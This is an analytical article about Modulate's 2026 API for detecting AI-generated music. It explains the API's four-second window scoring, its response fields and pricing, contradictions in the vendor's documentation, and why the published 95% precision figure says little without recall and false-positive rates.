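# Modulate's API for detecting AI-generated music

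## What Modulate launched, and for whom

AI Music Detection is a paid service that estimates, from the sound alone, whether an AI system generated the singing or the playing in a piece of music. Modulate, a voice-AI company in Boston, launched it on 24 June 2026 as an API, an interface that lets one company's software send data to another's and get a structured answer back. In the launch release, Modulate (2026) lists the intended buyers as streaming services, record labels, rights organisations, and distributors, the companies that deliver artists' and labels' recordings to the streaming services.

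A customer sends either a live stream or a finished audio file of up to 100 megabytes, in any of eight formats, including MP3 and WAV. According to Modulate's product web page, *AI Music Detection*, the software scores the recording in four-second windows and gives the whole clip one of three labels: AI vocal music, AI instrumental, or not AI music. It also returns percentages for how much AI singing and AI playing it found, a confidence value for each, and the score for each window. Ennis (2026), in *How to Detect AI-Generated Music with the Modulate API*, gives a sample result for an 89-second file labeled AI vocal music, with 56.5% for AI vocals at a confidence of 0.96 and 10.5% for AI instrumentals at 0.95. The customer decides how to use the result, and its own software might hold the upload for review, attach a label or let the track through.

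### How a prompt becomes a song

The API is meant to detect music made by generators, which are AI systems that produce audio from a prompt. Suno and Udio are two of the best known. A Suno user types a prompt and gets a complete song back in seconds (Lazarus, 2026).

Companies keep much of the engineering secret, but the usual design has two parts. Raw sound takes tens of thousands of numbers per second, so one neural network learns to compress recordings into a much shorter code and to expand that code back into sound. A second network learns from a very large collection of music with descriptions and lyrics. It learns which stretches of code tend to go with which words and which tend to follow each other. Given a request for a slow country song about a lost dog, it builds a new sequence of code to match. The decoder, the half of the first network that expands code, then turns the sequence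 into a waveform that any music player can handle.

Producers usually build a studio recording from stems, the components of a mix, such as the vocals, the drums or the whole accompaniment. They can combine human-made stems with AI-generated ones, and the result is called a hybrid track.

Mike Pappas, Modulate's co-founder and its chief executive at the launch, describes AI use in music as a spectrum in *Generated AI Music is Going Mainstream. Detection Should, Too* (2026). At one end are musicians who use AI for a chore such as mastering (the final polish of a mix), and at the other are people who upload whatever Suno returns. Between them are songs with human vocals over AI accompaniment, or with AI-written lyrics and a real singer. Pappas cites a 2025 survey by the music company LANDR in which 87% of artists used AI somewhere in their work. If that is roughly right, a rule against "any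 AI" would affect nearly every artist, so a service has to decide which uses it cares about before it buys a detector.

There is plenty of money behind the generators. Shulman (2026), in *The Next Chapter for Suno*, announced on 3 June that investors had valued the company at $5.4 billion. (Modulate's release has $4.5 billion, apparently with the digits swapped.)

### Why Pappas thinks disclosure falls short

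Several streaming services ask uploaders whether they used AI. "Disclosure is important, but that alone is not enough," Pappas said in the Modulate release. He argues that many of the people who upload generated music in bulk have a lot to lose by disclosing it. In the fraud he describes, someone generates hundreds of tracks, uploads them under invented artist names, and runs bots that stream them. People running such a scheme won't declare that they used AI. Royalties come from a shared pool, so each payment to a bot-streamed track leaves less for everyone else. Modulate says metadata and watermarks have a similar weakness to disclosure, since both depend on someone marking the file correctly at the source.

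Pappas was selling the remedy, but his argument does seem to show that a service looking for undeclared AI music needs some evidence the uploader doesn't control. The argument is weaker when applied to fraud. Streaming fraud is older than AI music, as Pappas notes, and the use of bots is what makes it fraudulent. A detector may not be able to distinguish a hobbyist's honest Suno song from a fraudster's, so a service would still have to look at who is streaming them.

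Audio detectors also can't be expected to find some uses of AI. If a language model wrote the lyrics and a person sang them, the recording is of a person singing, so only the uploader can disclose that AI wrote the lyrics. Pappas himself concludes that the industry probably needs both disclosure and detection, and the lyrics case is a better reason for that than the ones he gives.

### Who would use it, and which mistakes they can afford

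Detectors make two kinds of mistake, which can be quantified with three measures. Suppose a distributor receives 1,000 tracks, of which 200 are AI-generated and 800 are human-made. Its detector flags 160 tracks, and 152 of those are AI-generated.

- Precision is the share of flagged tracks that really are AI-generated: 152 of 160, or 95%.
- Recall is the share of AI-generated tracks that the detector flags: 152 of 200, or 76%.
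- The false-positive rate is the share of human-made tracks that it wrongly flags: 8 of 800, or 1%.

The numbers are invented, though the 95% matches the precision Modulate reports from its internal test. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on another. A customer can trade one off against the other by moving the threshold, the score above which it treats a track as AI-generated. With a higher threshold, the distributor would wrongly flag fewer musicians but miss more generated tracks.

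Whether to prioritize fewer false positives or higher recall depends on the business. Ennis suggests that a distributor with millions of uploads may want as few false positives as possible, because each one is a false accusation against a human artist. A rights team examining a handful of tracks before a deal might prefer high recall, since a person will check every flag.

Modulate lists several other potential buyers. Streaming services could label generated tracks or filter them out. Performing rights organisations, which collect royalties when songwriters' music is played in public, could check whether a work qualifies for payment, and publishers could check whether it meets the terms of a contract. Labels could vet the recordings that artists submit. For companies that license music to film and advertising, Modulate points to US Copyright Office guidance that a purely AI-generated work,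 without meaningful human authorship, can't be copyrighted. A licensing company that misses such a track may be selling rights that nobody holds. Modulate also suggests that other firms could build consumer tools on the API, such as browser extensions or a Shazam-like app that checks a song as it plays.

Modulate's marketing emphasizes hybrid tracks but overstates how well the product handles them. The launch release uses human vocals over AI backing as an example of why separate scores for vocals and instruments matter. A day later, Ennis wrote on Modulate's site that AI backing tracks under a live human performance were among the known gaps. He also wrote that the software occasionally mislabels heavily processed human recordings as AI, but the product page promises detection "without the false positives". The developer guide is a more reliable source for buyers.

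The number of buyers is unclear. Modulate wrote in June that it was already seeing "early market interest" from major labels and distribution platforms. SiliconANGLE's *Modulate launches AI music detection as synthetic tracks flood streaming* (2026) attributed this claim to the company. Hypebot's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (2026) also covered the launch, and neither outlet reported any test of the product besides Modulate's own. The product page mentions DistroKid, TuneCore and CD Baby only as examples of distributors that might want the product. As of early December 2026, no label, distributor or streaming service appears to have publicly identified itself as a customer.

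Music may also be a sideline for Modulate. When the company raised $25 million in September, *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls* (Dina, 2026) listed its technology's uses as fraud detection, supervising AI voice agents, and trust and safety work. The article also names Pappas as chairman and his co-founder Carter Huffman as the new chief executive.

### What it costs

Modulate lists music detection at $0.07 per hour of audio for both files and live streams, with volume discounts. It bills each request for at least 60 seconds of audio, so the minimum affects only clips shorter than a minute. A three-minute track costs about a third of a cent.

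At list price, a service that receives 75,000 three-minute tracks a day, or 3,750 hours of audio, would pay $262.50 a day, or roughly $96,000 a year. The number of tracks is realistic, since Pappas cites it as the daily count of fully AI-generated uploads at the French streaming service Deezer in April 2026, when they made up 44% of deliveries.

But a service would have to check every track, because it doesn't know in advance which ones are AI-generated. If 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day are 44% of the total, the service receives about 170,000 tracks a day, and checking them all would cost around $600 a day, or $218,000 a year. This is still cheap, because checking a track costs about as much as Spotify pays artists for one stream, which Pappas puts at $0.003 to $0.005.

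For a large service, the error rates matter far more than the seven cents, because the larger expense is likely to be staff to review flagged tracks. At the 1% false-positive rate in the invented example, a service of that size would wrongly flag about 950 human-made tracks a day. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, those tracks alone would take about 80 hours of work a day, not counting the time spent on correct flags.

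Modulate offers new users 1,000 free credits, worth $10 at the standard rate, according to its *Build Audio Projects With the Industry's Most Capable API*. That is enough to check about 140 hours of music, or some 2,800 songs, so a small label could run a respectable test of the API on songs whose origins it knows.

### From game chat to songs

For most of its history, Modulate has worked on speech. Pappas and Huffman, who met at MIT, founded the company in 2017, and it became known for ToxMod, a system that moderates voice chat in online games. Dina dates its use in *Call of Duty* to 2023. ToxMod has to determine, in real time and over the noise of a game, whether players are threatening each other or joking. Transcripts are unreliable for this because the same words can be friendly or vicious depending on the tone.

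According to SiliconANGLE's *Modulate's Ensemble Listening Model breaks new ground in AI voice understanding* (2026), Huffman's team kept adding models to ToxMod to deal with this, for emotion, timing, speaker identity and so on. On 20 January, Modulate (2026) announced this design as the "Ensemble Listening Model", in which many small specialised models each analyse one aspect of the audio and a coordinating layer aligns their results in time and combines them. Velma 2.0, the first product under that name, has more than 100 component models, and Modulate reported that it beat leading language models at understanding conversations on the company's own benchmarks. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was more reserved and told SiliconANGLE, "We'll soon see how good they really are."

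Velma already checked for synthetic voices. On 31 March, Modulate (2026) turned that check into a separate product, Velma Deepfake Detect, mainly to catch callers who use cloned voices to defraud banks and call centres. Modulate reported an equal error rate of 1.1% on a public leaderboard, which means the software can be set to miss about 1.1% of fakes while wrongly flagging about 1.1% of real voices. The product accepts files or live streams, analyses each recording segment by segment, and returns probabilities so that customers can choose their own threshold. Music detection, launched twelve weeks later, works in broadly the same way.

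Modulate's *Model Pricing* describes the music detector as a combination of "music content classification with synthetic voice detection", and Modulate also sells a version of each separately. So the company already had much of the technology before it started working on songs, which may help explain how a small firm released a music product so quickly.

It is harder to judge how much of the earlier success carries over. The same page describes the deepfake detector as a tool for audio with a single speaker. A pop chorus may have six pitch-corrected layers of one singer's voice over a band, so the 1.1% from the speech leaderboard is of very little use to a buyer interested in songs. The vocal half of the music detector has an obvious precedent, but the instrumental half does not, because neither ToxMod nor the deepfake product had to distinguish a generated piano from a real one.

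## How the API scores a recording, according to its documentation

According to Modulate's launch release, the API uses three models to score a recording. The first finds which parts of the audio contain music, speech or both, the second evaluates the vocals, and the third evaluates the instrumentals.

The first model may work like the content classifier that Modulate sells separately. According to Modulate's *Music & Speech Detection*, that classifier cuts audio into 192-millisecond frames and estimates how likely each frame is to contain music and how likely it is to contain speech. A singer over a backing track scores high on both. Modulate doesn't state whether the music detector uses this classifier.

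### From a file to four-second windows

According to Modulate's developer guide, the API scores a recording in four-second windows. If a window has enough vocal content, the API gives a probability that the vocals are AI-generated. It also gives a probability that the instrumentals are AI-generated, unless the window is mostly silent. Each probability comes with a confidence value. So singing over a band gets both probabilities, a guitar solo gets only the instrumental one, and silence gets neither.

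The API returns `null` for a window that the model didn't score. If a customer's software converts `null` to zero, it will treat the unscored audio as human-made.

It's unclear whether unaccompanied singing gets an instrumental score. A window of it isn't silent, so by the rule above it should. But Modulate also writes in the guide that a score is `null` when the window lacks enough of that kind of content, and a solo voice has no instrumental content. A customer could find out by testing an a cappella recording.

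The sources disagree more seriously about whether a window can get both a vocal and an instrumental score. In his June tutorial, Ennis says the software gives a vocal score to windows with enough singing and an instrumental score only to the rest. According to *AI Music Detection Batch*, Modulate's technical reference for uploaded files, the two scores are independent and a window can have both. Modulate's product page includes both descriptions.

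The difference matters most for pop songs, which have singing in most windows. If Ennis's description were right, the software would never score the accompaniment while someone was singing, so it could detect an AI backing track under a human singer only during the intro and instrumental breaks. The reference is probably more accurate, since it specifies the data that the API returns, and its sample response includes a window with both scores.

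### What each field means

A response for an uploaded file contains the following fields.

| Field | Contents |
| - | - |
| `primary_verdict` | The clip-level verdict: `ai-vocal-music`, `ai-instrumental` or `not-ai-music` |
| `vocal_percentage` | How much of the audio contains vocals, whoever or whatever made them |
| `instrumental_percentage` | How much of the audio contains instrumental music, whoever or whatever made it |
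| `silence_percentage` | How much of the audio contains neither |
| `vocal_ai_percentage` | The clip's AI-vocal score, from 0 to 100 |
| `instrumental_ai_percentage` | The clip's AI-instrumental score, from 0 to 100 |
| `vocal_ai_confidence` | Average confidence, from 0 to 1, across the windows with a vocal score |
| `instrumental_ai_confidence` | Average confidence, from 0 to 1, across the windows with an instrumental score |
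| `windows` | Start time, end time, content percentages, AI probabilities and confidence values for each window |
| `duration_s`, `latency_ms`, `filename` | Length in seconds, processing time in milliseconds, and the name of the file |

`vocal_percentage` measures how much of a track contains vocals, while `vocal_ai_percentage` measures how much those vocals appear to be AI-generated. Modulate gives the example of a track that is 90% vocal and 5% AI-vocal, which would be a song with singing nearly throughout and very little sign of AI in the voice. A distributor that mistakenly applied its AI threshold to `vocal_percentage` would flag almost every song with a singer.

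The two content percentages can add up to more than 100, because singing and playing usually overlap.

### How window scores become clip scores

Modulate calculates the two clip-level AI scores differently. For vocals, the software multiplies each scored window's probability by the window's length, adds up the results, and divides by the length of the whole clip:

**vocal score = 100 × (sum of p × d over scored windows) ÷ D**

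Here *p* is the probability that a window's vocals are AI-generated, *d* is the window's length in seconds, and *D* is the length of the clip. Windows without enough singing add nothing to the sum, but their length still counts toward *D*.

For instrumentals, the software divides only by the length of the windows that it scored:

**instrumental score = 100 × (sum of q × d over scored windows) ÷ (sum of d over scored windows)**

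Here *q* is the probability that a window's instrumentals are AI-generated. This is an ordinary average weighted by duration, and windows that are mostly silent don't affect it.

An 80-second clip, for example, has 20 four-second windows. If five of them contain singing, each with an AI-vocal probability of 0.96, and the other 15 have no vocals, the sum is 5 × 4 × 0.96, or 19.2 seconds. Dividing by 80 gives 0.24, or a vocal score of 24.

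The software averages confidence over only the five scored windows. If the model's confidence was 0.96 in each of them, the clip gets a vocal score of 24 with a confidence of 0.96. This combination of a low score and high confidence means that the clip contains little singing, but that the model rates that singing as very likely AI-generated.

Now suppose the five windows contain AI-generated piano at the same probability and the other 15 are silent. The instrumental score is 96, because the calculation excludes silent windows. If the other 15 windows instead contain human piano with an AI probability of 0.02, they count as scored windows and the score falls to 25.5.

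Modulate divides the vocal score by the full length so that a mostly instrumental clip with a brief burst of synthetic singing doesn't read as overwhelmingly AI-vocal. That's reasonable for a customer who wants to know how much of the clip is AI singing, but less helpful for one who wants to know whether the singer is real. In the 80-second example, a distributor with a threshold of 50 on the vocal score would let the track through, even though the model rated every sung window as almost certainly AI. A clip with singing in a quarter of its windows can't get a vocal score above 25.

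A score of 24 could also come from a clip with singing in all 20 windows and an AI-vocal probability of 0.24 in each. Most people would call that singer human. To distinguish the two cases, a customer can use the `windows` field to average the vocal probabilities over the windows that have one. This average, which the API doesn't return, is 0.96 for the first clip and 0.24 for the second.

### Modulate's sample response

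The developer guide includes a response for an 89.28-second file, the same one that Ennis printed in shorter form. The longer version shows that the clip is 87.5% vocal, 64.3% instrumental and 3.51% silent. It also shows two of the windows:

| | First window (0–4 s) | Second window (4–8 s) |
| - | - | - |
| Vocal content | 100% | 0% |
| AI-vocal probability | 0.97 | `null` |
| Confidence in it | 0.97 | `null` |
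| Instrumental content | 79% | 82% |
| AI-instrumental probability | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Confidence in it | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Under the formula, the clip's vocal score of 56.5 means that the scored windows add up to about 50.4 seconds of AI singing after weighting by probability. It doesn't mean a 56.5% chance that the vocals are AI-generated. Thirteen windows at 0.97 would produce exactly this score.

But singing fills about 78 seconds of the clip, so if thirteen windows account for the score, about 26 seconds of singing contribute almost nothing to it. The other windows might not have had enough vocal content to score, but this seems unlikely, because the eight that remain after excluding the second window would average 78% singing. More likely, the model classified some of the singing as human. If so, the sample is a hybrid track, and its `ai-vocal-music` label alone wouldn't show that. A customer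 with the full list of windows could check.

The example code in Modulate's guide prints the clip's instrumental result as "Instrumental AI: 10.5% (95% confidence)". The 95% is the average confidence across all scored windows, including any that the model classified as human with high confidence. A hurried reader could mistake it for 95% confidence that the software found AI instrumentals.

Modulate doesn't define confidence any further. In the sample, both instrumental confidence values are exactly twice the distance between the probability and 0.5. The first window has a probability of 0.42, which is 0.08 away from 0.5, and a confidence of 0.16. The second has a probability of 0.88, which is 0.38 away, and a confidence of 0.76. The vocal confidence is 0.97, but the same rule would give 0.94. Two windows are too few to establish this rule, but if it holds, the instrumental confidence for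 a window can be calculated from its probability and adds no further evidence. A confidence of 0.9 also may not mean the same thing for vocals as for instruments.

### Uploaded files and live streams

In batch mode, customers upload a complete file and get the whole response at once. In streaming mode, they open a connection, send audio as it arrives, and get a result after every four seconds of audio. Modulate recommends batch mode for screening uploaded tracks and streaming mode for monitoring live broadcasts or users' own streams.

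Batch mode looks fast enough for a large service. In the sample, the software took 1.333 seconds to process 89.28 seconds of audio. At that rate, a three-minute track would take about 2.7 seconds, and a service with 170,000 new tracks a day would need an average of five or six simultaneous requests. Modulate limits these, so the service would have to make sure its limit was high enough.

The 100-megabyte limit allows a little over nine minutes of uncompressed CD-quality stereo, or about 40 minutes of high-quality MP3. Modulate's product page and Ennis's tutorial list eight accepted file formats, but the batch reference lists 96 file extensions.

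To finish a stream, the customer sends an empty text message. The software then processes any remaining audio, sends a `done` message with the verdict and the clip-level scores, and closes the connection. Each connection gets one verdict, so a company monitoring a radio station would need to split the broadcast into songs itself or use the less accurate window scores.

The instrumental score in the closing message can differ from the live window scores. According to Modulate's *AI Music Detection Streaming*, the software scores each live window from four seconds of audio, then calculates a new instrumental score at the end from all the audio it has received. Modulate considers this final score more reliable because the model has more context. A few seconds of piano may be too little for a clear result. For example, the sample's first window has a score of 0.42, which is close to 0.5.

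In the guide's streaming example, the recording's length and vocal score match those in the batch example, but the final instrumental score is 41.8 rather than 10.5. If both examples came from the same file, a customer with an instrumental threshold of 30 would flag the track in streaming mode and pass it in batch mode.

However, someone seems to have put at least one of the examples together by hand rather than copying real output. In the streaming version, the first window has 87.5% vocal content, 64.3% instrumental content and 3.5% silence, which are the averages for the whole clip. In the batch version, the same window has 100%, 79% and 0%. A customer who plans to use both modes should still run the same songs through each before using one threshold for both.

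Only the streaming documentation mentions the calculation from the full audio, which is odd, because in batch mode the software has the complete file from the start. The published formula for batch mode averages the scores of separate windows instead. Averaging cancels out some random errors, but it wouldn't help with a sound that the model misjudges in every window. Modulate hasn't published a comparison of the two methods.

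Modulate's descriptions of streaming also conflict in two places:

- **When instrumental scores arrive.** One copy of Modulate's API overview has them arriving only in the closing message, and so do the product page and Ennis's tutorial. The guide and the streaming reference include one with each live window.
- **What happens to the vocal score at the end.** The guide mentions a new calculation only for instrumentals. In the streaming reference, the software recalculates the vocal score too, as the percentage of the clip "classified as AI-generated vocals".

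The streaming reference's wording suggests that the software decides whether each stretch of singing is AI and then counts the seconds, whereas the batch formula weights them by probability. This could change the score a lot. For a song with singing throughout and an AI-vocal probability of 0.4 in every window, the batch formula gives a vocal score of 40. If the streaming software counted only stretches above 0.5, the same song would score zero. The confidence values would also differ, because the references describe the streaming value as an average over only the audio classified as AI, and the batch value as one that includes every window with a vocal score.

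### Verdicts and thresholds

According to the API reference, the `ai-vocal-music` verdict covers both AI songs and AI vocal tracks, and none of the three verdicts is specific to hybrids. A fully generated song therefore gets the same verdict as an AI singer over a human band, and the customer has to look at the instrumental score to tell them apart.

Modulate's definitions are less clear about the opposite case, a human singer over an AI backing track. The reference defines `ai-instrumental` as AI-generated instrumental music "with no detectable synthetic voice", which would seem to include this song because a human voice isn't synthetic. Ennis defines the label as AI instrumentals with "no qualifying vocals", and a human singer presumably counts as qualifying vocals. By his definition, none of the three labels fits the song. A record label or publisher that cares about AI backing tracks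 would do better to check `instrumental_ai_percentage` directly.

Neither the batch endpoint nor the streaming endpoint accepts a threshold. The batch endpoint accepts only the audio file, and the streaming endpoint accepts an API key and details of the audio format. Modulate nevertheless advertises "tunable thresholds" that customers can set separately for vocals and instrumentals. Ennis also calls thresholds "a request-time parameter", which suggests that a customer can send its preferred threshold with the file.

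So the customer can't change how the software reaches its verdict. It can only apply its own thresholds to the returned scores, as Ennis also describes later in the same tutorial. For example, a distributor that wants to avoid false accusations could hold a track for review only if the verdict is `ai-vocal-music` and the average AI-vocal probability across scored windows is above 0.9. A rights team that wants to catch more AI-generated music could also review tracks labeled `not-ai-music` if either clip-level score is above 20.

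These numbers are invented, and Modulate doesn't suggest any starting values. Customers would have to choose their own by testing the API on songs whose origins they know, though this is still more flexible than a yes-or-no answer.

Ennis also proposes rules for parts of a song, such as flagging an AI chorus while ignoring the verses. But he and Modulate both advise judging a whole song by the clip-level verdict because single windows are less accurate, and these rules go against that advice. Window scores seem more useful for showing a reviewer where to listen.

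### What Modulate hasn't published

As of early December 2026, Modulate hasn't published the rule that turns the scores into a verdict. The sample shows that a vocal score of 56.5 can lead to a verdict of `ai-vocal-music`, but a buyer can't tell whether 30 or 10 would be enough, or whether the rule uses the clip-level scores at all. Ennis mentions "a set value" for deciding whether a window has enough singing to count as vocal, but doesn't give it.

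Modulate hasn't described the architecture of the three models or the recordings it trained them on. The streaming reference mentions "separated-audio frames" when explaining vocal confidence, which may mean that the software first splits the mix into stems and then scores the isolated voice. If so, a poor split could affect the vocal score by leaving some of the instruments in the vocal stem.

The company has also given two accounts of how its models detect AI music. Pappas writes that the approach starts with how authentic audio can sound under different conditions and recognizes AI music because it falls outside that range. Modulate's launch release instead describes a model designed to identify "broader AI generation patterns". Both accounts could be true of a system trained on human and AI music together, but they suggest different mistakes. A detector that flags whatever doesn't resemble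 known human music might wrongly flag an unusual human recording, such as one from a tradition missing from its training data, while one based on traces of generation might miss music from a new generator that leaves different traces.

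## What the company's accuracy figure shows

Modulate has published one accuracy result for its music detector. In the launch release, it reported 95% precision across 76 genres, from internal testing against "leading music generation models, including Suno 5.5". That means about one in 20 of the detector's flags for AI-generated music was wrong.

The result appears under the heading "Highest Accuracy Detection of AI-Generated Music", but the release contains no competitor's score, and the figure is for precision, not accuracy. Precision measures only the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 AI-generated songs and 10,000 human ones and flags 20, 19 of them correctly. Its precision is 95%, but it has missed 9,981 AI-generated songs. Modulate's detector is surely much better than that, but the published figure doesn't rule out such a result.

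### What Modulate left out

To interpret the 95%, a reader would need at least the following facts, none of which Modulate has published:

- recall
- the false-positive rate
- the number of tracks in the test
- the share of those tracks that were AI-generated
- the threshold or rule that decided what counted as a flag
- whether Modulate counted whole files or four-second windows

The smaller the test, the more luck could have affected the result. If the software flagged 100 tracks and got 95 right, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. With 2,000 flags and the same share correct, the range would shrink to about 94% to 96%.

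Modulate's accuracy figure is an average across 76 genres, so it doesn't show how accuracy varies between them. Suppose the software flagged 20 tracks in each genre, and 76 of the 1,520 flags were wrong. There could be one mistake in each genre, or 19 in each of four genres and none in the other 72. In the second case, the detector would be useless to a label that specialises in one of those four. Modulate hasn't named the genres or published separate results for them.

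The missing threshold matters because customers can apply their own thresholds to the API's scores. If the 95% describes the API's built-in verdict, a distributor that uses its own threshold will get a different precision and can't tell from the published figure how different.

Modulate warns that its results for single windows are less accurate than those for whole files. If the company counted windows rather than whole files in its test, its verdicts on whole songs may well be more than 95% precise.

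Modulate also named only one of the generators, Suno 5.5, and hasn't said whether it trained the detector on songs from those generators. Suno 5.5 is no longer current, because Suno released its v6 models in September, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

### Why the same detector can be right 94% or 50% of the time

Precision depends on how much AI music there is to find, as well as on the detector:

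**precision = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + (1 − s) × f)**

Here *s* is the share of tracks that are AI-generated, *r* is recall, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The top of the fraction is the correct flags, and the bottom is all flags.

Modulate hasn't published any of these three numbers, so this example uses assumed values. If half the tracks in its test were AI-generated and recall was 90%, the software would have flagged 450 of the 500 AI-generated tracks in every 1,000. If those 450 were 95% of all its flags, it would also have flagged about 24 of the 500 human-made tracks, a false-positive rate of about 4.7%.

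Suppose a streaming service uses this detector and 44% of its uploads are AI-generated, as at Deezer in April. Out of 10,000 uploads, the detector flags 3,960 of the 4,400 AI tracks and about 265 of the 5,600 human ones. Its precision is about 94%, almost the same as in the test.

At a distributor where only 5% of uploads are AI-generated, the software flags 450 of the 500 AI tracks and 450 of the 9,500 human ones. Precision is now 50%, so half of the flagged tracks are human-made. The detector is as good as before, but it checks far more human tracks and so wrongly flags more of them.

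The assumption about recall doesn't affect either of these precision figures. If the test was half AI, 95% precision means that the software flags AI tracks at 19 times the rate of human ones, whether its recall is 90% or 30%. The assumption about the test's AI share, on the other hand, matters a great deal:

| AI share of Modulate's test (assumed) | False-positive rate if recall was 90% | Precision where 44% of uploads are AI | Precision where 5% are AI |
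| - | - | - | - |
| 20% | 1.2% | 98% | 80% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 94% | 50% |
| 80% | 18.9% | 79% | 20% |

All three rows are consistent with the published 95% accuracy. The detector would be quite useful to the distributor in the best case, but in the worst case four out of five tracks it flagged would not be AI-generated.

Precision also doesn't show how many musicians are affected. At a false-positive rate of 4.7%, a service the size of Deezer would wrongly flag about 4,500 human-made tracks a day, even though 94% of its flags would be correct.

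If a company checks a catalogue in which every recording predates music generators, any recording the detector flags as AI-generated is a false positive, whatever precision the detector achieved in a test.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test. Real uploads could easily be harder or easier to judge than the songs Modulate chose.

Other companies have published more. ACRCloud, which sells a competing detector, reports precision of 99.98%, recall of 99.88% and a false-positive rate of 0.08% at a threshold of 50%. It also lists accuracy for ten generators, from 96.37% for Boomy to 99.97% for Lyria. ACRCloud doesn't give the AI share of its test, but the formula gives a share of roughly 80%. A distributor with 5% AI uploads could use the recall and false-positive rate to calculate an expected precision of about 98.5%.

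A buyer can at least work out what ACRCloud's figures would mean for its own catalogue, but they don't show that ACRCloud's detector is better than Modulate's. Like Modulate's figure, they come from an internal test, perhaps an easy one, and ACRCloud warns that compression, mixing and editing could change the results.

### "Without the false positives"

Modulate makes its boldest accuracy claims about digitally altered human recordings. Its product page promises detection "without the false positives". In a comparison table on that page, Modulate claims that the "industry standard" frequently produces false positives on autotune and compression, while its own software "reliably detects only AI-generated music or instrumentals". Pappas also writes that the model "isn't fooled by autotune or heavy compression".

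The 95% figure contradicts the promise of no false positives, because a detector with none would have 100% precision. Modulate contradicts the promise more directly in its API reference, where it warns, as Ennis does, that heavily processed or high-production tracks are "sometimes mislabeled as AI-generated". The warning was still there in November, five months after the launch.

Modulate doesn't specify how often "sometimes" is or define "high-production", which could describe most commercial pop. An autotuned vocal may not always be a problem, but the warning covers the kind of recording on which Modulate's marketing claims an advantage over other detectors.

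These mistakes probably aren't spread evenly among musicians. If the software misreads a certain style of vocal processing, it may flag song after song by an artist who uses that style, but never flag a folk singer who records with one microphone. The software would likely make the same mistake if it scanned the same recording again. Boisvert (2026) argues in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that detection tools are harming the independent musicians they should protect.

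### AI music that the software can miss

Ennis says the software can miss AI backing tracks under a live human performance. He says it can also miss AI-generated choral or background vocals, because it doesn't always recognize them as vocal content. He gives no miss rate for either.

The problem with choirs seems to arise before the software tests whether the voices are AI-generated. If it doesn't detect singing in windows that contain an AI choir, those windows get no vocal score, so lowering the vocal threshold can't fix the problem. The instrumental model may still score them, but Modulate doesn't explain how that model handles a choir misclassified as instruments.

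When a human sings over an AI backing track, the window should still get an instrumental score. A customer could lower its instrumental threshold and perhaps catch more of these tracks, but it would also flag more human bands. Without test results, the customer can't know whether the change is worthwhile.

The 95% figure wouldn't necessarily reflect either gap. Precision measures only the tracks the software flags, so missed tracks don't affect it. The software could miss every AI choir in a test and still score 95%. Modulate also hasn't said whether its test included hybrid tracks, or what it counted as a correct answer for them.

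### Why the speech result says little about music

Modulate has much better evidence for the 1.1% equal error rate of its speech deepfake detector than for its music detector's accuracy figure. Modulate's *Benchmarks* lists the speech detector as first of 18 systems on the Speech DF Arena leaderboard on 19 August 2026. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that evaluates every system on the same 14 datasets with the same metrics, so a company can't pick an easier test for itself.

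But all 14 datasets consist of speech. Modulate notes in *Deepfake Detection results* that they contain no non-speech audio such as hold music, and that the only languages are English and Mandarin. When the deepfake detector encounters hold music in a real call, it returns "no-content" and excludes that audio from scoring. Its success on the leaderboard therefore doesn't show how well it handles instrumentals.

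The accuracy figure also shows little about how well the API detects AI-generated singing. The fakes in the datasets come from methods such as speech synthesis and voice conversion, which makes one person's voice sound like another's, and not from generators that produce a voice and a band together.

An equal error rate is more informative than precision because it doesn't depend on the share of fakes in the test. Modulate hasn't published one for music. If half the music in its test was AI-generated and it set the threshold where both error rates were equal, 95% precision would imply an equal error rate of 5%, about four and a half times the 1.1% rate for speech. Both conditions are guesses, but they show that applying the speech rate to songs could be misleading.

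Even the speech figure needs some care, because the average equal error rate allows a different threshold for each dataset, while the pooled rate uses one threshold for all of them. Modulate's *Our approach to benchmarking* describes the pooled rate as the measure of whether a single threshold works everywhere, which is what a customer usually needs.

Modulate's documentation gives the pooled rate as 1.1% too. However, a copy of the leaderboard on Modulate's sales page gives 1.586%, as does *Teffic-Audio*, a July report by the Amphion Team (2026), whose own speech detector achieved 1.454%. The 1.1% may be the average rate, copied into the wrong column. If so, Modulate was wrong to claim first place on both measures, though its speech detector would still be very good.

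### No outside test so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Modulate's music API. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), one public test of AI-music detectors, evaluated two commercial detectors, from Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, but not Modulate's. Modulate's list of third-party results covers only speech deepfakes and transcription.

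In its guide to benchmarking, Modulate points out that a vendor chooses the test set for its own internal tests, and that readers can't see this choice in the published number. It adds that the scoring code for such tests is unpublished and the results can't be reproduced. These are good reasons to give Modulate's 95% figure little weight.

A buyer could measure one of the missing numbers, the false-positive rate, by running the API on recordings released before music generators existed, since every flag would be a mistake. The free credits cover about 2,800 songs. The API would flag about 130 of them if its false-positive rate were 4.7%, and 28 if it were 1%.

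Old recordings won't represent every current production style, so the buyer should also include recent songs, especially heavily processed songs, by artists whose working methods it knows. To estimate recall, it would need a separate set of songs from current generators, including Suno v6. With both error rates and an estimate of the share of its uploads that are AI-generated, the buyer could calculate the precision to expect, which would be more useful than Modulate's 95%.

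## Why generated music can be told apart from recordings

Most people can't identify generated music by ear. In a Deezer survey that Pappas cites, 97% of 9,000 respondents failed to pick out the AI-generated tracks in a blind test. Software can do better, partly because it can measure traces too faint for people to notice.

### Why decoders leave regular peaks

The best-understood traces are decoder artefacts. A generator's internal code has far fewer values per second than finished audio, so the decoder has to fill in the rest. Many decoders do this with transposed convolution layers, which insert zeros between the values they receive, then blend the result using a short list of learned weights called the kernel. The layer's stride is the number of values it outputs for each value it takes in.

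Suppose a layer with a stride of 4 receives the constant signal 1, 1, 1. Inserting three zeros after each value gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. This is a repeating pulse, which has energy at its repetition rate and at multiples of that rate, so the layer has added tones that weren't in its input.

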